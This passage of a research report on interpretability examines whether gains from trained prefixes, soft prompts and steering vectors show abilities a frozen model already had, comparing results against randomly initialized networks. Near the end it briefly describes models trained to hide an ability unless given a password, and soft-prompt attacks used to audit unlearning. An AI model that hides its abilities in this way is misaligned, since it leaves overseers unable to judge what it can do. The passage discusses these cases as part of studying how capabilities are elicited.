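| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
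| Supertags, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

With all the labeled text, the untrained LSTM came within about 3 points of the trained language model at predicting parts of speech. It also beat an LSTM trained on the same 63 million sentences to reproduce its input, which reached 91.8%. But with 1% of the text, the untrained LSTM fell below the baseline, while the trained language model lost about 2 points.

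Zhang and Bowman suspected that with enough examples, the probe memorized combinations of neighboring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a single hidden vector. The untrained LSTMs did better than any of the trained ones because their hidden vectors kept more detail about the surrounding words. The language model's vectors, however, made grammar easier to learn from few examples. The number of examples needed was therefore more informative than the final score, as with Donoway and colleagues' measure of elicitation.

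The result of such a comparison also depends on which parts are random. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM also had random word vectors, but *No Training Required* (2019) keeps pretrained word vectors and combines them into sentence vectors with three kinds of random encoder, including random LSTMs. It reports surprisingly good results on sentence classification. That comparison can show how much training the encoder helps, but not how much information the word vectors already contain.

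### Random labels and random weights

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a different check, the control task, which keeps the model and changes the labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, the same one in every sentence. For example, "run" might always be tagged as an adverb and "the" as a plural noun. No language model could have learned these assignments beforehand, so the probe has to memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

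The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Both were tested on ELMo, a pretrained language model built from LSTMs, and on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors.

| Source of the hidden vectors | Linear, real tags | Linear, random tags | Hidden layer, real tags | Hidden layer, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
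| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 97.0% | 88.2% |

The larger probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy with real tags on ELMo's first layer is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6% but hardly affected its accuracy on real ones.

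A control task assigns each word a random tag and measures how well the probe can memorize these tags from a given set of vectors. If the probe does badly on the random tags, memorizing one tag per word cannot explain its success on real ones. A random-weight control keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained one. If the probe does much worse on the untrained network, the architecture, the inputs and the probe's own training are not enough to explain the original score.

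Comparing a probe's accuracy with that on an untrained model can lead to a different conclusion than testing the probe on random tags. On real tags, a linear probe scored only 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained LSTM, which suggests that ELMo's training added almost nothing. But random tags were much harder for the probe to memorize from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied less on word identity there and more on something ELMo had learned.

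The gap was wider for a task that depends on relations between words. A simple probe that had to find the word each word grammatically depends on scored 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the untrained LSTM.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which give each word one random tag, are unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in a control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the model really encodes the property. The linear probe's selectivity of 20.6 points on the untrained LSTM is a reason for caution about that interpretation. None of that selectivity can come from training the LSTM, though some may come from ELMo's word vectors.

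Researchers have since adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' probability of ranking a successful state above an unsuccessful one exceeded the controls' by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes had detected more than position.

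### A prefix as the probe

*Probing via Prompting* replaces the separate probing classifier with a trained prefix and tests this method on both a pretrained and a randomly initialized GPT-2. Few other studies of prefixes on language tasks include such a direct control with random weights.

To label "Disney" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand," GPT-2 receives the prefix, the sentence, a separator, the word "Disney" and an end marker. Its next token should be a special symbol for "organization". The researchers added one such symbol per label, with random vectors that they never trained. Training adjusts only the prefix to make the frozen network produce the right symbol.

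The five tasks were:

- the part of speech of a word
- the type of a phrase, such as a verb phrase
- the type of a named entity, such as an organization or a date
- the role of a phrase in relation to a verb, such as who did something
- whether two expressions, such as "Disney" and "it", refer to the same thing.

The prefix had 200 positions for the first three tasks and 20 for the others. In the smallest GPT-2, 200 positions contain about 3.7 million numbers, 100 times as many as the weight matrix of a linear probe for part of speech. The researchers compared the prefix with two ordinary probes, one linear and one with hidden layers, and trained each for one pass through the data. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

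| Task | Model | Prefix | Probe with hidden layers | Linear probe | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Pretrained | 94.3% | 94.0% | 89.6% | 12.6% |
| | Random | 13.1% | 47.9% | 38.8% | |
| Phrase type | Pretrained | 86.7% | 82.1% | 71.3% | 35.7% |
| | Random | 36.0% | 45.2% | 42.7% | |
| Named entity | Pretrained | 93.8% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 15.9% |
| | Random | 15.9% | 35.9% | 29.8% | |
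| Role | Pretrained | 85.5% | 84.1% | 77.4% | 33.4% |
| | Random | 33.4% | 53.1% | 48.0% | |
| Same reference | Pretrained | 90.5% | 87.1% | 81.2% | 78.3% |
| | Random | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | |

The prefix was the best probe on the pretrained model but the worst on the random one. The researchers conclude that a prefix learns much less by itself than an ordinary probe does, and that its high scores on the pretrained model therefore show that GPT-2 encodes these properties. They acknowledge that even on the random model, the prefix learned which label is most common.

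The two models' scores differ greatly, but the random model's may be low partly because the probe was poorly trained. On different text, Zhang and Bowman's probe reached 93.7% on an untrained LSTM, and just memorizing each word's most common tag gave about 90%. Here, the probe with hidden layers reached only 47.9% on the random GPT-2, so it evidently failed to learn the usual tags for most of the common words. The random network may have been badly scaled, or one pass may have been too little training. Genewein and colleagues' coin experiments show that a trained prompt can work well on a random transformer, at least on a simple task.

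The researchers then gave each distinct word a random part of speech, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

| Model | Tags | Prefix | Probe with hidden layers | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Real | 94.3% | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| Pretrained | Random | 74.5% | 69.6% | 48.8% |
| Random | Random | 7.7% | 45.7% | 35.8% |

On the pretrained model, the prefix learned random tags better than either ordinary probe, so by this measure it was the least selective of the three. This seems to contradict the first result. *Probing via Prompting* resolves this by noting that accuracy on random tags depends on the model as well as the probe, since all three methods did much worse on the random network. A control task therefore doesn't isolate what the probe can learn by itself.

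The same result weakens the conclusion that prefixes mainly extract what GPT-2 already encodes. The researchers made up the random tags, so GPT-2 could not have learned them in pretraining. With a trained prefix, it still produced this arbitrary mapping from words to tags well enough to score 74.5%, while the same method scored only 7.7% on the random model. A pretrained model can therefore outscore a random one by 67 points on knowledge that neither had before the prefix was trained. Pretraining presumably helped by making words easy to tell apart and by providing attention that a prefix could direct to the relevant word.

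Memorizing one tag per word is not enough to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence, and it helps even less with a phrase's role, so some of the grammar in the first experiment may have come from GPT-2's pretraining. But a random-weight control alone cannot separate that grammar from what the prefix added.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns in a model's activations without labels. It rebuilds each hidden vector $x$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large collection:

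$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and nearly all the weights $z_j$ are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each weight, or latent, corresponds to a concept, such as legal language or a particular city.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this method on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the hidden vector had entries and used 32 at a time. They compared the trained models with several random versions. One used the weights from before the first training step. Others drew new weights with the same means and variances as the trained ones, and either kept the trained embeddings or redrew them too. As a negative control,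 they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

A language model was used to score the latents. It read passages in which a latent was active, wrote a description of the pattern, and then used the description to judge whether tokens marked in other passages really activated the latent.

The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while the negative control stayed near chance. Trained and random versions differed more in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one of one-layer transformers and one of models of chess games, in which trained models did clearly better than random ones.

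The latents of the trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. In one random network, a latent in layer 20 was active for "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which all contain the token "Stark". In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 was active for "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, but latents in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe.

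These latents probably reflect sparse structure in the input. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z has only a few nonzero entries. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but leaves $z$ just as sparse. Experiments with small random feed-forward networks suggest that nonlinear layers can also make their outputs look sparser.

Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title emphasizes the scores. They argue that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find learned concepts in trained models, though they do not deny that autoencoders do so.

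Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the directions $d_j$ started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. This version scored close to ordinary autoencoders on how well a language model could describe the latents (0.87 vs. 0.90), how well a single latent identified a concept such as a profession or a language (0.69 vs. 0.72), and how well changing latents edited facts (0.73 vs. 0.72).

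However, a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning, because such a direction can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with some other useful direction. Two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model tested typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Freezing the directions completely lowered the fact-editing score to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. Concept identification scores barely fell, and both versions scored 0.70 in one setting. But that test picks the best of 73,728 latents, so some are likely to match a concept by chance.

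In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Mapping an algorithm onto an untrained network

Another method intervenes on a network's hidden vectors to test whether the network carries out a particular algorithm. In the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". One algorithm for predicting this word checks whether the giver is the second person mentioned. If so, it outputs the first person's name, and otherwise it outputs the second person's.

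To look for this intermediate step in a network, researchers train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that converts a hidden vector into another of the same length. They choose some entries of the new vector to represent the order of the names. They run the network on two sentences, replace those entries in the first with the ones from the second, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the remaining frozen layers. If the second sentence has the other order, the answer should switch from "Juana" to "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

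Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, this method can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, and that the remaining layers can produce every possible answer from some hidden vector. The map can then identify the input from its hidden vector and calculate the intermediate step, so the network does not have to. When the entries are swapped, $\phi^{-1}$ can send the combination to any vector from which the remaining layers give the right answer.

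The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments also included networks that don't. The table summarizes the experiments on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. These experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

| Network | Solves the task? | Match with a complex map |
|---|---|---|
| Random, all sizes | No | 100% |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million weights | No | Good, but lower than in the random versions |
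| Trained, 160 and 410 million weights | Yes | Near 100% |

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. In another experiment, a complex map reached over 80% on a small random feed-forward network whose task was to compare two pairs of vectors.

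The random networks scored perfectly on sentences with names that had appeared in training, but poorly on sentences with new names. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable for their order. Like the prefix that learned random tags, the map was a trained component that performed much of the task.

The theorem's conclusion no longer follows if the maps are restricted to linear functions, but a linear map would miss any variable that a network encodes nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks but know of none in a pretrained large language model. This supports using linear maps in practice. But Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may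 learn part of the task.

### What the vectors contain and what the model can do with them

A network's activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Testing only whether that information is present is too easy, because a random network that keeps every input distinct passes. Probes are informative when they show that the property is easier to read from a trained network than from the input or a random network, as in Zhang and Bowman's tests with few labels.

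Even when a probe can read information from a model's activations, a prefix may not be able to make the model use it. On the random GPT-2, a linear probe identified 29.8% of named-entity types, while the prefix did no better than always choosing the most common type. The activations contained some usable information, but for the prefix to work, that information also had to pass through the remaining random layers and produce the right output symbol. A prefix's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

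A pretrained model may also contain information that has little effect on its normal behavior. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this the "presence-versus-use gap" and argues that better probes have not closed it. *Probing via Prompting* tried to measure use. For each of the five tasks, the researchers removed the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most to the prefix and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting ordinary text.

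Removing 96 random heads from GPT-2 raised the loss from 3.42 to 6.94. Removing the heads for named entities raised it to 7.64, compared with 7.21 for part of speech and 7.04 for roles. Part of speech had the highest probing score of the five tasks, but its heads mattered less to the model's predictions than those for named entities or shared reference.

This test is weakened by the fact that the removed heads may do many other things. Without its 96 heads, the part-of-speech prefix scored 1.9%, below the 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag. A prefix trained from scratch on the remaining heads could probably have learned at least that tag, so the low score shows only that the old prefix had stopped working. The model may still have contained the information.

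## Whether gains from trained prefixes and steering vectors show ability that was already there

When training a few vectors improves a frozen language model's performance, researchers often conclude that the model already had the ability. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report such gains.

In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, trained vectors placed between an image and a written question help a model find objects in unfamiliar kinds of images.

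Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train soft prompts for mathematical word problems. Each prompt started as the embedding of a written instruction, such as an instruction to split the problem into cases. The model then wrote several solutions to each problem, and training made the correct ones more likely.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning on word problems, but trained one steering vector per layer.

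The table gives average precision out of 100 for object detection and the percentage of word problems solved correctly. The last column shows results from training far more parameters.

| Study and model | What training changed | Numbers trained | Before | After | Larger update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Your Model Already Knows*, Qwen3-VL 8B | 1 to 3 input vectors | 7,168 on average | 10.8 | 14.2 | 14.2 (LoRA) |
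| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 soft prompts of 32 vectors | 98,304 | 53.4% | 66.9% | 74.1% (all weights) |
| Sinii and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 vector in each of 32 layers | 131,072 | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% (all weights) |

None of these experiments included a random-weight control.

Sinii and colleagues see their results as support for the view that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the pretrained network already has. They assume that steering vectors can strengthen a network's existing features but not add new ones. This makes the argument circular, because under that assumption any gain from a steering vector would count as elicitation, even in a random network.

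Part of Llama's rise from 1.1% may also come from better formatting, because the reward counted an answer only if the model put it in a marked box. A version of Llama that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as with full training.

### Evidence that the model already had the ability

Other results from these experiments and similar ones support elicitation better than the frozen weights do. One comes from the way reinforcement learning works. In its simplest form, training adjusts the vectors in proportion to

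$$a = r - b$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the average reward for all the solutions to the same problem. If every solution is wrong, $a$ is 0 for all of them and the vectors stay as they are. The model must therefore solve some problems before training can improve anything. It may later learn to solve harder ones, so this argument covers only the starting point.

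Giving a model several attempts at each problem shows how much it could do before tuning. Xu and colleagues' untuned 1.5B model got 53.4% of its attempts right on average, but it solved 78.9% of the problems at least once in four attempts. Soft prompts raised the average to 66.9%, which is still below 78.9%, so much of the gain may come from more reliably solving problems that the untuned model could already solve. They also raised the share of problems solved at least once to 85.8%, so the tuned model solved some problems that the untuned model missed in all four attempts.

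Replacing a trained vector with ordinary text is an even better test of whether the ability was already there. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single steering vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It gave more than half of the improvement that full training gave on six sets of math problems, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its solution with the word "To". When they removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each problem instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The word "To" contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve those extra problems.

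Written prompts reproduce less of the other gains. For finding objects, the best automatic search over written prompts reached 12.5, half of the rise from 10.8 to 14.2. The search used the same ten labeled images per domain, so even the written prompts may have given the model new information. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, written instructions raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 3.5 points, while trained soft prompts raised it by 13.5. On Qwen3 4B, the instructions lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 53.5%, while the trained soft prompts raised it to 72.0%. Better wording might have closed these gaps, but nobody has found wording that does.

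*Your Model Already Knows* also reports a failure that fits the elicitation view. On medical images, neither the soft prompt nor LoRA scored above 1 out of 100, while a specialist detector trained on the same ten images per domain reached 35.3. The paper suggests the model lacked the medical knowledge. If a few vectors could easily teach object detection from ten images, they should have taught some of it on medical images too. But medical images may be harder to learn from.

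### How much a small intervention can contain

The trainable budget limits how much content training can supply. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by training only 13 numbers. These numbers adjusted the weights through a very small adapter, so this is neither a prefix nor a steering vector, but the arithmetic applies to any intervention. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers hold

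$$13 \times 16 = 208 \text{ bits}$$

or 26 bytes, enough for 26 letters of plain text. That is far too little to store a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of the method must have come from pretraining. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

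This argument is much weaker for soft prompts. Xu and colleagues' 98,304 numbers could hold about 197,000 bytes at the same precision, as much as a short novel. Training probably uses only a small part of that capacity, but the capacity is too large to rule out teaching. Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length as a measure of the information that training supplies. It could help distinguish teaching from elicitation, and *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that the two differ on this measure.

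*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a single vector can hold. The paper examines unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Other researchers had trained soft prompts to recover supposedly deleted facts and taken success as a sign that the facts were still there.

Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing models trained on facts about invented authors with models that had not been trained on them. One model needed an average of 2.95 trained vectors to produce the right answer when it had been trained on the facts and 3.07 when it had not, a difference small enough to be chance. For a second model, the averages were 3.21 with that training and 3.11 without it. The vectors could evidently supply the answers by themselves.

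They then trained soft prompts to make a model output random strings of characters. One vector was enough for a string of 150 characters. With 94 possible characters at each position, such a string contains

$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits}$$

and no model could have learned it in pretraining. A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, so the string takes up only a small part of it.

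Chen and colleagues trained each soft prompt on the same answer it later produced. The studies of reasoning and object detection used new test items, so the vectors could not simply have contained the answers. They could still have contained something more general, such as a rule or a description of what to look for.

*Your Model Already Knows* offers a hint of this. When the researchers left the object's name out of the question, the trained vectors moved close to the model's vectors for image patches showing that object. The model could already match one patch with another, but the labeled images supplied the information about which object to find.

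The same paper's experiments with a simulated robot are harder to explain as elicitation alone. Trained vectors raised the success rate from 5.0% to 23.3% on one task and from 5.0% to 31.7% on another. On a third, they lowered it from the frozen model's 30.0% to 21.7%. The researchers suggest that the vectors replaced a working behavior with one overfitted to the ten training demonstrations. When they stopped training early, the success rate on this task was 45.0%. Early training may therefore have brought out an existing skill before further training replaced it with a worse one learned from the demonstrations.

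### Embedding tables, prefixes and steering vectors

How badly the inference from frozen weights to prior ability fails depends on the intervention.

A gain from a trained embedding table is not, by itself, evidence that the model already had the ability. Zhong and Andreas's randomly initialized transformers solved four tasks perfectly with trained embeddings, and Liu and colleagues proved that an embedding can encode an entire smaller network.

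Gains from trained soft prompts and prefixes also don't show that the ability was already there, and the counterexamples are simpler. Genewein and colleagues made a randomly initialized transformer a good predictor of coin tosses by training 768 numbers. Counterexamples on pretrained models include Chen and colleagues' random strings and the prefix that taught GPT-2 made-up parts of speech with 74.5% accuracy. The frozen weights could not have contained the random strings or the made-up parts of speech.

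A steering vector at the last layer is a different matter. If $u_t$ is the unembedding row for token $t$ and $h$ is the final hidden vector, adding $v$ changes the token's score to

$$u_t \cdot (h + v) = u_t \cdot h + u_t \cdot v$$

The second term is the same for every input, so apart from some rescaling by the final normalization, the vector can only shift each token's score by a fixed amount. It can correct a tendency to give too many low ratings, for example, but it adds no information that distinguishes a biased reply from a fair one. That information has to come from $h$, and therefore from the frozen layers. In this case, it is nearly sound to infer from the frozen weights that the ability was already there.

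A steering vector added at an earlier layer passes through nonlinear functions, so its effect can vary with the input. If added just before a random feed-forward layer, it might switch off unhelpful neurons, as the trained pixels do in Englert and Lazić's theorem on reprogramming. Their construction does not directly apply to GPT-2, because it requires a layer to have no more neurons than inputs, and GPT-2's feed-forward layers have four times as many neurons as inputs.

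Sinii and colleagues' first study trained a vector at every layer, which can shift the model's activity at many points. This is closer to training only the biases, which was enough for Williams and colleagues' random feed-forward network to learn seven image tasks. None of the random-transformer experiments described so far trained only steering vectors, so it is unclear how much a random transformer could learn this way.

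In their second study, Sinii and colleagues also transferred steering vectors between related models. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version of that model 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version gave the base model only 38% of the gain it got from its own. Transfer shows that the vectors use directions the two models share, presumably from their common pretraining. It does not show whether the vectors elicited an ability or taught one, because vectors that taught one model something new should also work in a close relative.

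### When a constant shift replaces a prefix

Evidence about steering vectors does not automatically apply to prefixes. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) tuned prefixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to label online comments with any of five categories, such as insult or threat. They measured performance with F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong labels and is 1 when all labels are correct. In one set of runs, the prefixes raised F1 from 0.61 to about 0.81.

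The researchers then removed the prefix and calculated the average change it had made to the model's hidden vectors. For every comment, they added this same average at each position where the model generated its answer. This recovered only 6.7% to 10.0% of the prefix's gain. Even that may be too high, because they chose the layer and strength of the shift on the same examples they used to measure the gain.

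The average might have been a poor choice of vector, so they also trained a constant vector at the last layer to imitate the prefixed model. With this vector, the model scored 0.543, below the untuned model's 0.617 in that test. A trained matrix that calculated a different correction from each hidden vector reached 0.765, recovering 79% of the prefix's gain. The same kind of matrix recovered 89% of a soft prompt's gain.

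The prefix's effect therefore varied from comment to comment. A vector trained at an earlier layer could also have had varying effects, but Aleksandrov and colleagues trained their constant vector only at the last layer.

This result does not settle whether the prefix elicited an existing ability to label comments. A linear probe could already read most of the label information from the untuned model's middle layers, which suggests that the prefix helped the model use information it already had. But the probe also learned from labeled examples, and a prefix can itself store content, from which attention can select the relevant part for each comment.

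Aleksandrov and colleagues also tried untrained padding of the same length as a soft prompt. The padding changed the model's hidden vectors considerably but lowered the score. A large change in hidden vectors is therefore weak evidence that an intervention has found a hidden ability.

### What the random networks leave open

The success of random transformers does not show that training prefixes or steering vectors taught the pretrained models to reason or find objects, because the random transformers had far more trained parameters relative to their size. For retrieval, Zhong and Andreas trained 626,688 parameters in a network with about 25 million frozen ones, while *Your Model Already Knows* trained 7,168 in a model with 8 billion.

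The tasks also differ. Predicting coin tosses takes little more than a running average, while solving a word problem requires reading English and carrying out several steps in the right order. Zhong and Andreas also gave every token its own trained vector, which a soft prompt cannot do.

The results from random networks show that freezing a model's weights is not enough to establish that it already had an ability. To find out how much a particular intervention can achieve without pretraining, researchers would have to test it on the same task in a randomly initialized network.

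### How to run the control

The experiments described in this report suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose a task with short answers, such as labels or ratings, and set aside validation and test items. Where possible, the test items should include names and words that are missing from the training data, because a trained vector can memorize facts about individual words.
2. Make random copies of the model with the same architecture. Initialize some with the software's default settings and others with the mean and standard deviation of each pretrained weight matrix, since bad scaling alone can make a random network look useless. Report whether the copies keep the pretrained embeddings.
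3. Train the same intervention on every model, with the same data, number of vectors and number of steps.
4. Tune the learning rate separately for the pretrained model and for each kind of random copy, using the validation items. Rothermel and colleagues found that tuning could nearly remove a gap between pretrained and random networks or make it several times larger.
5. Repeat each experiment with several random seeds, drawing new weights for the random copies each time.
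6. Repeat the training with shuffled labels. Scores on the test items should then be no better than always choosing the most common label. If they are better, the test items have probably leaked into the training data.
7. For comparison, score the untuned pretrained model, the same model with untrained padding, and the same model with the best written prompt available.

These methods are unstable across seeds. *Your Model Already Knows* reports that scores varied by 20% to 28% between seeds, and on one robot task the success rate ranged from 10% to 30%. Most of its main results come from single runs.

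It also helps to check whether a random copy can fit the training items. If it cannot, the training may have failed for technical reasons, and the result is weak evidence of what the random network could do. For example, Elsayed and colleagues' random image classifiers looked nearly useless until Englert and Lazić corrected their normalization.

Researchers should also separate gains in format from gains in content. Aleksandrov and colleagues scored the labels with and without a strict rule about their order. Without the rule, most of the gain from automatically optimized written prompts disappeared, while the gains from soft prompts and prefixes remained. A similar check on Llama's boxed answers would show how much of the rise from 1.1% to 70.4% came from solving more problems.

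The control takes fairly little compute. A typical training run in *Your Model Already Knows* took about two hours on one graphics processor, so trying five learning rates and then repeating the best one with five seeds would take about 20 hours for each kind of random copy.

### How to read the result

If the random copy does as well as the pretrained model, the gain is not evidence for or against the pretrained model already having the ability. A model that can already recognize insults would still score well with a prefix, even if the same prefix could also let a random network recognize them from a few common words.

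If the randomly initialized copy fails even though its training worked properly, pretraining mattered. But the pretrained model may just have been easier to teach, without already having the ability. For example, the prefix that taught the pretrained GPT-2 made-up parts of speech had almost no success with the randomly initialized one.

The random copy could also do better than the pretrained model. Training on one task can leave a network with fewer features useful for another, as Englert and Lazić's theorem on trained classifiers suggests.

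Random transformers could not write coherent children's stories even with fully trained embedding tables, so a random copy of Llama with one trained vector per layer would almost certainly fail at tasks with long answers, such as word problems. Reinforcement learning would not get started, because no solution would earn a reward. This failure would only show that a model needs to be able to write before it can explain a calculation, which nobody disputes. A model pretrained on text without any mathematics would be a more useful comparison.

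Results between these extremes are easy to misread. In a hypothetical test with four possible answers per question, guessing gives 25%, a pretrained model with a trained prefix scores 85%, and a randomly initialized copy with its own trained prefix scores 60%. These scores don't show that the prefix taught 35 points' worth of ability and elicited the remaining 25.

This subtraction assumes that the prefix teaches both networks equally well. If the pretrained model had none of the ability but was easier to teach, then training the prefix supplied all 60 points above chance. If the model already had the whole ability and the prefix only made it answer in the right format, then all 60 points were elicited, even though the same prefix can teach a random network quite a lot. The scores of 85% and 60% fit both cases.

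Subtraction gives the wrong share even if the prefix does teach both networks equally, because a model may already know some of the answers that the prefix teaches. Suppose a network knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

An accuracy of 60% then means that the random network knows 46.7% of the answers, and 85% means that the pretrained one knows 80%. If the answers the pretrained model already knew are a fraction $e$, independent of the ones the prefix teaches, then

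$$1 - (1 - 0.467)(1 - e) = 0.8$$

which gives $e = 0.625$. The pretrained model would have known 62.5% of the answers beforehand, while subtraction would give only 33.3%.

The untuned model's score would not show whether the ability was already there. The model could score 25% because it lacks the ability or because it gives its answers in the wrong form.

Made-up categories would narrow the range. In the invented example, the researchers could replace the real answers with ones that follow an arbitrary rule of about the same difficulty, which no model could have learned in pretraining. If the pretrained model with a prefix reached 80% on new questions that follow this rule, the model would be easy to teach, and its 85% on the real task would be weak evidence of prior ability. If it reached only 35%, teaching would be a less likely explanation for the 85%. It is difficult, however, to find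 an arbitrary rule that is as hard to learn as the real task.

A model with a known hidden ability could provide the opposite comparison. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested methods for bringing it out. Training a prefix on such a model would show how many examples and trained numbers elicitation takes when the model certainly has the ability. If the prefix in the invented example needed far more of both, that would be evidence that it taught the ability. But an ability that researchers have hidden may be easier or harder to bring out than one that ordinary training left unused.
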